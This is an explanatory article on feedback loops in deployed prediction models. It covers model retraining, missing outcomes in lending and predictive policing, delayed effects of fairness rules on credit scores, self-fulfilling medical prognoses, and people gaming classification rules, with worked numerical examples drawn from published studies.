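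At ε = 0.6, for example, the version without memory settles at 2.5, while successive models in the version with memory go 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 and keep rising. This happens because the immediate response is only part of the total. If the prediction rises by 1 and stays there, the outcome rises by 0.6 at first but eventually by 1.5. Someone running a short trial would measure 0.6 and wrongly conclude that retraining was safe.

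Brown and colleagues also study a method in which the developer retrains only after people have finished adjusting to the current model. If some groups learn about a new model later than others, this method reaches a stable result after about as many rounds of deployment as constant retraining, but with less retraining. It would not help in the example with ε = 0.6, where people's full response is too strong.

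The world also changes for reasons unrelated to the model, and *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) addresses this situation. Hardt shows that if the feedback stays weak enough, the effect of the starting model still fades under such changes, but the model may never stop changing.

A bigger practical problem is that nobody knows the distribution map. Kehrenberg and colleagues are not aware of any work that has recorded one from real deployments. Such a record would cover only the models that someone had tried, and collecting it could be expensive or unethical. Researchers therefore invent the response, or add an invented response to real data, as in the credit simulation. The theorems are proved, but how strongly people respond in a particular market still has to be measured.

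Experiments can give a sense of scale. In the Mexican credit-card experiment, raising the interest rate from 15% to 45% increased default by about 2.5 percentage points. If a bank would make that change for a customer whose predicted risk was 20 points higher, ε would be 2.5/20, or 0.125. Retraining would settle quickly, with differences in default about a seventh wider than without the model. This is a rough guess for one kind of influence, but it suggests that runaway feedback is not the main worry there. Even if the model is stable, the bank's interest rates could still be causing some of the defaults it predicts.

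Another weak point is the assumption that people's responses change smoothly as the model changes. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) points out that institutions often act on whether a prediction crosses a cutoff. For example, public schools in Wisconsin predict which students will graduate, and researchers found that the chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff for extra help. A tiny change in the model can therefore have a large effect on a student near the cutoff.

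As an extreme case, suppose the outcome is 1 when the prediction is 0.5 or less and 0 when it is higher. A model that starts by predicting 0 will switch between 0 and 1 each time it is retrained and will always be wrong, so no stable model exists. Even when a stable model exists, finding it can belong to a class of problems with no known efficient algorithm.

Farina and Perdomo avoid this problem by looking for a stable mixture of models, from which the developer chooses one at random each time. They prove, without assuming anything about how people respond, that a training method produces such a mixture if its average error approaches, over time, that of the best fixed model chosen in hindsight. One method that works here is to retrain on all the data collected so far, not only the latest batch. In the cutoff example, the models are then 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6 and so on, gradually approaching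 0.5.

This result is impressive, but the mixture is stable only in the sense that no single model would have done better on the data the mixture produced. In the example, the mixture's error approaches 0.25, the same error as always answering "50%". Choosing models at random may also be hard to defend when the choice decides which student gets help.

Most of these results assume that the developer sees everyone the model affects. In practice, a company tests a model on a sample and then releases it more widely. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much worse the model could do after the wider release. In the worst case, people in the sample behave as predicted while everyone else does the opposite, so the model succeeds in the trial and fails after release. The possible gap between trial and release performance grows with the share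 of people in the sample whose data change in response to the model.

Purely as an illustration, the researchers apply the calculation to records of 60,147 people in Germany who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, 1,816 of them, or 3%, had a change in at least one recorded feature. The records contain no actual predictions, and the researchers treat these changes as responses to a model that assigns job training. They find with 95% confidence that the model's error on the wider population would exceed its training error by at most 0.3 on a logarithmic scale. A gap of 0.3 would be large, since predicting 50% for every yes-or-no question gives an error of 0.69 on that scale. The 3% who changed account for 0.29 of the 0.3 limit.

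Rodemann and colleagues recommend relying on the first model, fitted before anyone had responded, and using later data to estimate how strongly people respond. The first model has the tightest guarantee but not necessarily the lowest error, so this need not conflict with the earlier advice to retrain until the model is stable. The lender's first model did worse after release than any of the later ones. A cautious developer could keep the first model as a baseline and test retrained versions against it.

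Even Hardt's result, which holds when a model changes the mix of cases in almost any way, requires every kind of case to keep appearing in the data. A lender that refuses everyone in group B breaks this condition, because it never finds out which of them would have repaid.

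## Checking whether the model chooses its own evidence

The lender that refuses everyone in group B has a problem that researchers call selective labels, meaning that its own decisions determine which cases have a known outcome, or "label". Police have the same problem if officers find crime only where software sends them. When the model is wrong about the people or places it rules out, no new records show the error, so it can persist however many times the model is retrained.

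### What a lender can't learn from its own borrowers

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives a small example. Suppose a lender has two types of applicant, one making up 90% of the total and the other 10%, and all of them would repay. The lender's model is crude and can only treat the types alike or favour the smaller one. If the lender saw everyone's outcomes, the best-fitting model would treat the types alike and accept everybody.

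But suppose the first model slightly favours the smaller type of applicant, and the lender accepts only that type. They all repay, so retraining strengthens the preference until it reaches the highest value the lender allows. The model now rates 90% of applicants as bad risks, although none of them has ever defaulted. It still looks nearly perfect on the lender's records. Nobody changed their behaviour in response to the model, so the whole error comes from the missing outcomes for rejected applicants, and the earlier guarantees about retraining don't cover missing outcomes.

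Tests on past borrowers have the same problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that tests on approved applicants misstate how accurate and fair a credit model is for all applicants. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that a lender can still compare acceptance rates between groups, because it knows whom it accepted. However, equal acceptance rates are only weak evidence that a model works well. In a simulation in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019), lenders that began with a very strict cutoff learned rules that accepted both groups at equal rates but were useless for choosing borrowers.

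One response is to assume the worst about rejected applicants, within a plausible range. Valdrighi and colleagues tested this in a simulated lending market based on real credit scores. After 400 rounds, the range for rejected applicants' chance of repaying was 16% to 24% on average, and the model performed almost as well as one trained on every outcome. But the method requires knowing how sharply repayment can change between similar applicants, which a lender with a fixed cutoff can't learn from accepted applicants alone. In one version of the experiment, the researchers estimated this from a small group of applicants accepted at random.

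### An urn model of police patrols

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, study the problem with one police officer and two districts, A and B. An urn contains red balls for A and black balls for B. The share of each colour represents the software's estimate of that district's share of crime. Each day has three steps:

1. Draw a ball at random and put it back.
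2. Send the officer to the district of that colour.
3. If the officer finds a crime there, add another ball of the same colour.

The goal is to give each district a share of patrols equal to its share of crime. Nothing that happens in the district the officer isn't patrolling affects the urn. The assumptions are otherwise generous, since the officer finds crime at its true rate in both districts.

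If crime is equally common in both districts, each should get half the patrols. In the urn model, however, A's share of patrols settles at a random value, drawn from a beta distribution that depends only on the starting balls. With one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely, so there is a one-in-ten chance that one district ends up with more than 95% of patrols. More starting data makes the result more predictable but no more accurate. If the urn starts with 600 red and 400 black balls, A's share will almost certainly settle near 60%.

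If the officer finds crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, B should get about 52% of patrols, but in the long run it gets all of them. When patrols start evenly split, 52.4% of new balls are black on average. Once B gets 52.4% of patrols, that figure rises to 54.8%. B's share keeps growing because the percentage of new balls that are black is always higher than B's current percentage of patrols.

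This shift can be very slow, though. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, keeps every ball and grows at the average rates, B gets 90% of patrols only after about 35 billion recorded crimes. When the difference in crime is this small, the starting data and early luck matter much more in practice. The shift is faster when the difference is larger or when the software discards old records.

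### Oakland's drug records

PredPol, a program that almost sixty American cities were using by 2015, gives recent crimes more weight than old ones. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, applied its published algorithm to drug crime in Oakland, California. They estimated where drug users lived by combining a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use varied little across the city, but police had recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere.

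The researchers ran the algorithm for each day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, even though the two groups' estimated drug use was roughly equal. When they assumed that officers would record 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, its predictions became increasingly concentrated in those places.

PredPol's defenders could object that it doesn't predict drug crime, and that people don't always take drugs at home. Lum replies in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the study used drug crime because a health survey provided data independent of the police. About 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession, and the feedback result doesn't depend on knowing where drug users live. These are reasonable answers, but the study shows what the algorithm would do with this kind of data,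 not what PredPol did in any city.

Ensign and colleagues put the same data into their urn model. The two districts with the most records started with 609 and 379 balls. Their estimated drug use was 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, so the first district should have received 56.7% of patrols. Each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing each day, and over 1,000 simulated days the first district's share of patrols tended to 100%. They also compared the first district with a randomly chosen one that had only 7 past records but an estimated 2.36 incidents a day. The randomly chosen district should have received 39% of patrols but ended up with almost none.

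Residents also report crimes, including in places without a patrol. If these reports count as much as the crimes officers find, the paper's formula gives the first district about 60% of patrols instead of 100%. In the example with crime rates of 10% and 11%, B's share falls from 100% to about 54%, close to the correct 52%. So independent reports can remove most of the error if residents report crime at its true rate everywhere and patrols don't affect how much they report. But in a simulation of PredPol itself, runaway feedback persisted even with many reports.

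### Correcting the records

To correct this, Ensign and colleagues propose keeping a smaller share of records from districts that are more likely to be patrolled. After the officer finds a crime, the software draws a second ball and adds a ball for the crime only if the two drawn balls have different colours. The software therefore keeps 10% of the records from a district that gets 90% of patrols, and 90% of the records from a district that gets 10%.

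Here is the calculation for 1,000 patrols, if officers find crime on 10% of visits to either district:

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Patrols | 900 | 100 |
| Crimes found | 90 | 10 |
| Chance of keeping each record | 10% | 90% |
| Records kept | 9 | 9 |

The raw records make crime look nine times as common in A, but the corrected ones show no difference. If the rate in B were 11%, the software would keep 9.9 records there on average, which is the right ratio to A's 9. However, this correction discards 82 of the original 100 records. A department could instead keep them all and divide each district's count by its share of patrols, giving 90/0.9 and 10/0.1, or 100 each. Survey statisticians use the same method when some people are more likely than others to be in a sample.

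In the simulations, the repaired urn approached the correct shares. PredPol with the same filter fluctuated around them, but its predictions remained noisy.

The repair needs several assumptions:

- The department knows how likely each district was to get a patrol, and that chance is never zero. No formula can correct records that don't exist.
- Its records distinguish crimes that officers found from crimes that residents reported, since the filter should apply only to the first kind.
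- Officers are equally good at finding crime everywhere. If they stop more people in A and so record crime on 20% of visits there, the table would show 18 records against 9, and A would seem to have twice as much crime.
- Patrols don't change the amount of crime.

Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that the repair might fail if recorded crime doesn't track true crime.

### What happened in Los Angeles

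The strongest evidence against the fear of racial bias comes from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map of twenty boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. An algorithm drew the map on some days and a human analyst drew it on others, and officers didn't know which. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) found no significant difference in the racial mix of arrests between the algorithm's days and the analyst's. Brantingham and Mohler had helped to develop the algorithm.

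The total number of arrests in each division didn't change significantly either. Adjusted for the number of days, arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled, from 169 on the analysts' days to 326 on the algorithm's days. The algorithm's boxes also contained more crime, and the number of arrests per crime was similar or lower. But an unchanged racial mix can still mean more arrests of Black people in the targeted places, and inside the boxes these arrests rose from 82 to 182.

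The researchers didn't measure stops, searches or short detentions, and they couldn't tell whether the usual pattern of arrests was already biased. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) adds that the trial didn't examine where patrols would concentrate after long use of the algorithm. The trial was poorly suited to that question because the algorithm and the analysts took turns directing patrols in the same divisions, and both sets of patrols affected the same crime records.

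The trial also used burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which victims usually report. Brantingham and colleagues say pessimism may be warranted if a department predicts arrests or crimes that depend on officers' discretion. That is compatible with the Oakland results, since the loop should be weaker when most records come from victims. Victims' reports can still mislead, as in a simulation of Bogotá described by Semsar and colleagues, where software predicted too few hot spots in districts where victims reported a smaller share of crimes.

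Patrols may also prevent crime, which the urn model leaves out. Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, studied a large American jurisdiction that in November 2019 changed which crimes PredPol used. PredPol kept calculating the old boxes without sending them to officers, so Jabri could compare similar places with and without the instruction to patrol. Serious property and violent crime fell by nearly 30% in active boxes, and there were signs that recorded traffic incidents rose. Arrests of white people for serious violent crime fell, with no comparable fall for Black people, so the racial disparity grew.

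Jabri concludes that the direction of the loop depends on which crimes the software uses. If patrols deter burglary, a box's predicted risk falls after police visit it, which dampens the loop. If patrols uncover traffic offences, more visits lead to more records. But the evidence for deterrence is mixed. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) cites evaluations of such tools that found they did not help prevent crime.

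### A comparison with ordinary hot-spot policing in Baltimore

Police also used past crime records to choose patrol areas before they had predictive software. Semsar and colleagues therefore compared PredPol with ordinary hot-spot policing, which sends officers where recent crimes cluster. They used Baltimore's crime records to simulate 300 days in the city, in eight settings that varied the number of officers, the type of crime and whether residents' reports counted. One version of hot-spot policing used a month of records and another used a year.

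PredPol detected the most crime on average in seven of the eight settings. It also had the smallest gap in police presence between Black and white neighbourhoods in five settings, or six after accounting for each neighbourhood's share of crime. But its bias grew faster on most measures. Police became more unequally distributed among neighbourhoods over time in all eight settings with PredPol, in six with the one-month method and in three with the one-year method. By the last day, the one-year method was detecting the most crime in six settings. A city that ran only a short trial could therefore choose the system that does worse later.

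The direction of the bias depended on which crimes the data included. Patrols shifted towards white neighbourhoods in most settings when PredPol used all recorded crime, but towards Black neighbourhoods when it used only aggravated assaults.

These results depend on treating Baltimore's recorded crimes as all the crimes that happened. If police had recorded too much crime in Black neighbourhoods in the past, the simulation would understate over-policing there. The researchers also gave every crime the same 40% chance of being reported and assumed that patrols deter nobody. The comparison is useful for choosing between systems in Baltimore, but another city can't use it to predict which neighbourhoods its own software would favour.

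### Finding the missing outcomes and paying for them

The practical test is to list the decisions a model can lead to and ask which outcomes nobody will ever see.

| Decision | Seen | Never seen | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | Repayment by borrowers | Whether rejected applicants would have repaid | Fund some of them at random |
| Patrol | Crimes that officers find or residents report | Unreported crimes elsewhere | Random patrols or a survey of victims |
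| Bail | Conduct of people released | What people in jail would have done if released | Compare lenient and strict judges |
| Medical test | Results for patients tested | Illness in patients not tested | Test some of them at random |
| AI agent's filter on its own actions | Results of actions it takes | Results of actions it blocks | Audit some blocked actions at random |

Random exploration means making some decisions by chance instead of by the model's score, to see outcomes that would otherwise be missing. In its discussion of the agent's filter, *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) adds that the rate of random audits must not depend on the model's scores. If loan officers picked the rejected applicants who seemed most promising, the sample would again be selective.

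A Nigerian company that lends through a phone app did this on a large scale from August 2019 to February 2020, approving 4% of new applicants whatever their credit score, unless they triggered a fraud alert. *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2022) reports that first loans averaged about $15, at interest of 15% to 22% a month. In the survey sample, which also included people approved in the usual way, 23% of borrowers defaulted at least once. Automatic approval improved well-being after about three months, mostly by reducing depression, and the study found no large short-term harm.

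To estimate the cost of such a test, suppose a similar lender makes $15 loans to 200 people it would normally reject, and 40% of them default. It loses $1,200 on the defaults and earns about $320 in interest from the rest, so the test costs about $900. The lender learns the repayment rate of rejected applicants to within about seven percentage points. A lender making $10,000 loans could lose up to $800,000 on the same 80 defaults, so it might start with smaller loans or with applicants just below the cutoff. *Hidden Tails* (2026) offers a way to rank missing outcomes by how much uncertainty observing each one would remove relative to its cost.

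Exploration can also reduce performance only slightly when the stakes of each decision are low. In a simulation of debt collection, *JUBILEE* (2026) finds that making 8% of decisions at random lowered the expected score, measured in dollars per decision, by about 0.5%. The simulation didn't estimate the full effect on cash collected.

According to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), the US tax agency trains its risk model on a random sample of audits and never on the audits that the model selects. From 2006 to 2011, the sample contained roughly 13,000 to 15,000 audits a year, and more than half of them, some 7,000 or 8,000 a year, found nothing to correct. The burden on those taxpayers doesn't appear in the agency's budget.

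Random patrols would impose a similar burden on residents and take a long time to detect small differences between districts. For an 80% chance of distinguishing a crime rate of 10% from one of 11% at the usual 5% significance level, police would need to make about 15,000 random visits to each district. Far fewer visits could show that a district with almost no recorded crime has plenty of it, and a survey of victims could show this without sending any officers.

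Random exploration is sometimes unacceptable. Doctors who predict recovery from a brain injury can't make life-or-death treatment decisions at random, yet those decisions determine whose recovery anyone observes. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) instead uses experts' estimates of what would have happened to patients whose recovery couldn't be observed. It evaluates the model on these patients separately, to keep the experts' estimates separate from observed recoveries.

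## Checking whether people are better off after the decision

A lender's customers could end up worse off even if the lender knew what happened to every applicant and predicted repayment accurately. Many fairness tests would miss this too, because they compare groups only at the moment of the decision.

### When a fairness rule lowers credit scores

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked what fairness rules do to people's credit scores afterwards. In their model, borrowers who repay gain points and borrowers who default lose them. If ρ (rho) is the chance of repayment, then:

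expected change in score = ρ × gain − (1 − ρ) × loss

In the simulations, a borrower gains 75 points for repaying and loses 150 for defaulting, so the expected change is 225ρ − 150, where ρ is the probability of repayment. The expected change is zero when ρ is two thirds. A borrower with an 80% chance of repaying gains 30 points on average, while one with a 50% chance loses 37.5.

In this invented example, group A has 100 applicants in five bands of 20, and the bank lends to the safest applicants first. The last column shows the average change for the whole group, counting people without a loan as zero.

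| Chance of repaying | Repay and default | Total change in the band | Group average if the bank lends down to this band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18 and 2 | +1,050 | +10.5 |
| 75% | 15 and 5 | +375 | +14.25 |
| 60% | 12 and 8 | −300 | +11.25 |
| 30% | 6 and 14 | −1,650 | −5.25 |
| 15% | 3 and 17 | −2,325 | −28.5 |

Liu and colleagues plot this average against the share of the group that gets loans and call the graph the outcome curve. The curve rises until the bank has lent to every applicant above the two-thirds line, then falls.

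"Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" compares each point on the curve with the result when a bank only maximises profit. If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, the bank needs an 80% chance of repayment to break even. It therefore lends only to the top band, and group A gains 10.5 points. Lending to between 20% and about 61% of the group raises scores by more than this, which the paper calls relative improvement. Between 61% and 74%, scores still rise, but by less than under profit maximisation (relative harm). Above 74%, the average score falls (active harm).

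Now add a larger group B, with 800 applicants who have a 90% chance of repaying and 200 who have a 72% chance. Three lending rules give group A very different results:

- **Profit maximisation.** The bank lends to 800 people in B and 20 in A. Group A gains 10.5 points on average.
- **Equal selection rates.** The bank must lend to the same share of each group. Cutting back in B would cost it more than lending to risky applicants in A, so it lends to 80% of both. Group A loses 5.25 points.
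- **Equal true positive rates.** The bank must lend to the same share of the people in each group who would repay. In B it reaches 720 of 864 such people, or five sixths. To reach 45 of the 54 in A, it lends to 60 applicants, and group A gains 11.25 points.

Equal selection rates cause active harm here even though the bank approves four times as many people in group A as it would for profit alone. Equal true positive rates raise the average, but the 20 borrowers with a 60% chance of repaying still lose 15 points each on average.

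With other numbers, the rules would rank differently. Liu and colleagues prove that either fairness rule can raise a group's average score, lower it or leave it unchanged. The danger of lending too much is greatest when the disadvantaged group is small, because the bank then loses little by overlending to it. Requiring equal true positive rates can even give the group fewer loans than profit maximisation would, if inequality within the group is high. Profit maximisation can't lower the average score as long as the ratio of loss from default to gain from repayment is higher for the bank than for the borrower.

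The researchers also ran the three rules on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times its profit on a repaid loan, equal selection rates lowered Black applicants' average score, while the other two rules had similar effects to each other and didn't lower it. When a default cost ten times the profit, none of the rules lowered the average, because the bank was so cautious that even equal selection rates didn't make it lend enough to do so. The scores and repayment rates were real, but the researchers assumed that repaying a loan raises a score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. The case for fairness rules is also stronger if the bank underestimates how likely the disadvantaged group is to repay, since it would then lend that group too little without them.

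The weakest assumption is that refusal does no harm. Liu and colleagues themselves note that a rejected application may slightly lower a credit score, and that in some settings a wrongful refusal could badly damage a person's later prospects. Suppose each refusal in the example does as much harm as losing 30 points, perhaps because someone can't repair the car they drive to work. Group A's average change is then −13.5 under profit maximisation, −11.25 under equal selection rates and −0.75 under equal true positive rates. Profit maximisation, which gave a clear gain when refusal was assumed harmless, is now the worst of the three. It falls behind equal selection rates once a refusal does more harm than losing about 26 points.

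Credit records aren't enough to tell whether people are better off after a lending decision, because they show little of what happens to those who are turned down. The Nigerian lending experiment measured well-being directly and found that automatic approval improved it, a benefit that a credit score would not show.

### Accurate prognoses that harm patients

In medicine, a model can harm patients while its measured accuracy improves. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain end-stage cancer. Because of side effects, the hospital decides to reserve it for patients likely to live longest. Its model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so doctors stop giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing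 tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these patients lose a treatment that was helping them.

The table adds invented numbers for 100 patients of each kind. The accuracy measure is the AUC (area under the curve). It is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Who gets radiotherapy | Slow-growing: alive at six months | Fast-growing: alive at six months | Total alive | AUC |
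|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, before the model | 60 | 40 | 100 | 0.60 |
| Slow-growing only, using the model | 60 | 20 | 80 | 0.71 |
| Fast-growing only | 60 | 40 | 100 | 0.60 |

The model's policy causes 20 more deaths, and the AUC rises because the outcomes of the two kinds of patient now differ more. The opposite policy would have spared just as many people the side effects without causing any more deaths, but the AUC would not have improved.

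As with hospital readmissions, a falling AUC can be a good sign. Suppose 20 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have a heart attack without treatment, and doctors use a model to give the high-risk group a drug that halves the risk. Each group now has 10 heart attacks, and the AUC drops from 0.60 to 0.50. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC would withdraw it, and ten more patients would have heart attacks.

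Checking calibration, which means whether a predicted risk of 40% comes true 40% of the time, doesn't show whether a model helped or harmed patients. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts 40% survival for fast-growing tumours and only 20% survive, so the check would show that something had changed. But the heart-attack model would fail it too, because patients do better than predicted. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, either treatment stayed the same or the change in treatment had no effect on the outcome, so a useful model should fail the check after deployment.

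These results assume that doctors previously treated everyone or no one, and that the model sorts patients into two groups. In that simple case, the old policy and the change in AUC are enough to work out whether deployment helped. In simulations with a range of treatment effects, harmful models could have a stable or rising AUC even when the effects were not extreme. How often this happens in real hospitals is unknown, but it is plausible for small cell lung cancer, where doctors use prognostic scores specifically to avoid overtreating patients with poor prospects.

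*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how such a mistake could persist. Suppose a hospital denies ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to anyone with a predicted survival chance below 10%. If this rule excludes patients who have had a stem-cell transplant, their survival may get worse. Because of the selective labels problem, the hospital would have no new results for such patients on ECMO, so doctors may never notice that better machines could now save some of them.

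*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes self-fulfilling predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. When doctors withdraw treatment because of a poor prognosis, some of the patients who die would have died even with treatment. Their records look the same as those of patients whom treatment would have saved. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, which would limit the error from self-fulfilling predictions but also leave less data to learn from.

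A hospital that uses a risk cut-off to decide who gets treatment needs to know whom the treatment helps, and an accurate risk estimate doesn't contain that information. Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, reject the broader claim that any prediction model is futile or harmful unless it models cause and effect. They argue that such models are meant to estimate a patient's risk, not to show what would happen if doctors changed something. That is fair when a model only helps a ward plan its staffing.

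### Hospital models that alter each other's data

Even a model that saves lives can damage the records that later models learn from. Akhil Vaid and colleagues at Mount Sinai and the University of Michigan simulated this in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (*Annals of Internal Medicine*, 2023), using 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. They varied how often doctors acted on predictions of death or acute kidney injury, and how well the treatment worked.

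The researchers compared models by setting each to catch 90% of the patients who would have the bad outcome, then measuring its specificity, the share of other patients it correctly leaves unflagged. When a hospital retrained its mortality model once on patients the model had helped to treat, the model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity. When a hospital used a kidney model and then built a new mortality model, the new model lost 8% to 15%. When both models ran at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

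Retraining goes wrong because the new records reflect successful treatment. Patients with the warning signs used to die, but many survive once doctors respond to the alert, so the new model learns that the signs are fairly safe. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) simulates an extreme version in which acting on an alert removes all the risk. The first model cuts the rate of bad outcomes from about 50% to 3%. A model retrained on the new records misses the danger, and the rate returns to about 50%.

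Retraining can still help. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, retraining twice a year raised the average AUC for 2018–2023 from 0.875 to 0.893. That simulation tested how well a model kept up with a changing world, whereas Vaid and colleagues added the effect of doctors acting on the model's predictions. Real hospitals face both, and Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every case. They also point out that hospitals rarely know in advance how often doctors will follow a model or how much good it will do.

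In the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, Vaid recommends that hospitals track which patients a prediction has affected. A hospital can use these records to try to estimate the risk patients would have faced without the model. Boeken and colleagues show how. Suppose 100 patients have the same warning signs. Doctors who see the alert treat 90 of them, of whom 9 die, and leave 10 untreated, of whom 4 die. A model retrained on these outcomes would put the risk at 13%. But suppose the doctors had recorded their plans before seeing the alert, and had planned to treat only 30. At the same death rates (10% with treatment and 40% without), 3 of those 30 and 28 of the other 70 would have died, so the estimated risk without the model is 31%.

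The correction works only if the treated and untreated patients are otherwise similar, or if the hospital has recorded the relevant differences. If doctors left those 10 patients untreated because they were already dying, the true figure is lower than 31%. If doctors had treated all 100, there would be no untreated patients to learn from.

### Training a model for what happens later

Liu and colleagues suggest that a lender aiming to raise a group's credit scores should directly maximise the group's average gain, within a limit on lost profit. In the lending example, the bank would lend to the top 40 applicants in group A, who gain 14.25 points across the group. Counting the profit on one repaid loan as 1, this costs the bank 5 of its 410 in profit, compared with 25 for equal true positive rates and 75 for equal selection rates. But the bank must know how loans and refusals affect people.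 If a refusal does 30 points of harm, the bank should lend to 60 applicants instead. Using different cut-offs for different groups may also face legal challenges.

Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, replace the known formula with past data. Their algorithm, ELF, needs records of what an earlier model predicted for each person and how that person was doing later, such as their savings rate after two years. It works in three steps:

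1. Split the records in two, and use one part to find an accurate model that seems likely to meet the chosen target for later well-being.
2. Use the other part to estimate what people's later well-being would have been under the new model.
3. Return the model only if the estimate meets the target with enough confidence. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

The second step reweights the old outcomes. If the old model approved a certain kind of applicant 20% of the time and the new one would approve them 60% of the time, each approved applicant's later outcome counts three times. Each refused applicant's outcome counts half, because refusals would fall from 80% to 40%.

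Weber and colleagues tested ELF on records of young people leaving foster care. The target was that neither Black nor white people should do worse than under the old model. Over 500 trials, ELF never returned a model that missed this target, while every method that enforced an ordinary fairness rule consistently missed it for at least one group. But ELF needed more data. With 1,000 records, its accuracy was 83%, compared with more than 90% for the other methods, though the gap narrowed as the data grew.

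The later outcomes in this comparison were synthetic, generated from a formula in which a favourable prediction directly improved a person's well-being. Only ELF used those outcomes in training. The test shows that the method works when its assumptions hold, but it doesn't show whether the method would help real people leaving foster care.

One of those assumptions is that the old model sometimes made each decision the new one might make. A bank with a fixed cut-off violates this assumption because it has never lent to anyone below the cut-off. A bank also has to separate the effect of its decisions from everything else that shapes people's finances. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) divides the gap between groups' later gains into a direct effect of the policy, an indirect effect that runs through people's environment, and a part that comes from the environment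 alone, which the bank can't remove by changing its lending rule.

ELF's guarantee also assumes that the world stays the same between collecting the data and using the new model. A bank that measures savings after two years is always learning from people who applied at least two years ago. Such data can become outdated quickly. In the first wave of COVID-19, the mix of patients changed so much that one hospital temporarily switched off its sepsis alerts, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023).

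## Predicting how people will adapt to the model

A lender's data can also become outdated because applicants learn what the lender is looking for. In strategic adaptation, people change the data a model uses about them to get a better result. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) describes two cases that did not involve machine learning. In Indonesia, a census question about flat-screen televisions led people to under-report ownership by 16% in a later survey, to look poorer. In Colombia, local officials learned the formula used to decide who qualified for social programmes, and the resulting manipulation was worth 7% of the national health and social security budget.

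### A game with two moves

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) treats the problem as a game. An institution publishes a rule for accepting people, and each person then decides whether to change the features the rule uses. In the paper's example, a school counts the books in applicants' homes because children from homes with many books tend to do well. Parents respond by filling the attic with books that nobody reads. People adapt only when acceptance is worth more to them than the money or effort the change takes, so the institution can predict who will adapt and choose its rule accordingly.

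Suppose an exam has a pass mark of 70. Passing is worth 10 to each candidate, and each extra point costs 2 in coaching that teaches only exam tricks. Up to five points are worth buying, so everyone who would score at least 65 without coaching now passes, assuming that candidates who would only break even still buy it. The institution therefore raises the mark to 75. Now only candidates who would score at least 70 without coaching pass, as the institution originally intended. But a candidate who would score 72 without coaching has to spend 6 on it to get a pass that used to be free.

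*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) calls this cost the social burden and defines it as the average cost that qualified people would have to incur to be accepted, whether or not they choose to do so. The table assumes one candidate at each whole score from 60 to 79, with those at 70 or above qualified.

| Pass mark | Unqualified who pass | Qualified who fail | Social burden |
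|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 72 | 3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 75 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 77 | 0 | 2 | 5.6 |

Candidates spend a total of 30 on coaching whether the pass mark is 70 or 75. The five unqualified candidates who narrowly pass spend it when the mark is 70, and five qualified candidates spend it when the mark is 75.

Milli and colleagues prove that this trade-off is general, as long as it takes more effort or money to look more qualified. Any rule that is more accurate than the ordinary one after people have adapted also raises the social burden. They think the best choice often lies between the extremes, like the mark of 72 here. For example, an aid agency that targets help after a disaster can't afford to waste much on people who game its rule, but the people in real need are the least able to meet extra requirements. An institution could also raise the mark gradually, because people take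 time to learn a rule. Self-published romance authors worked out how to game Amazon's book recommendations by swapping tips in private chat groups.

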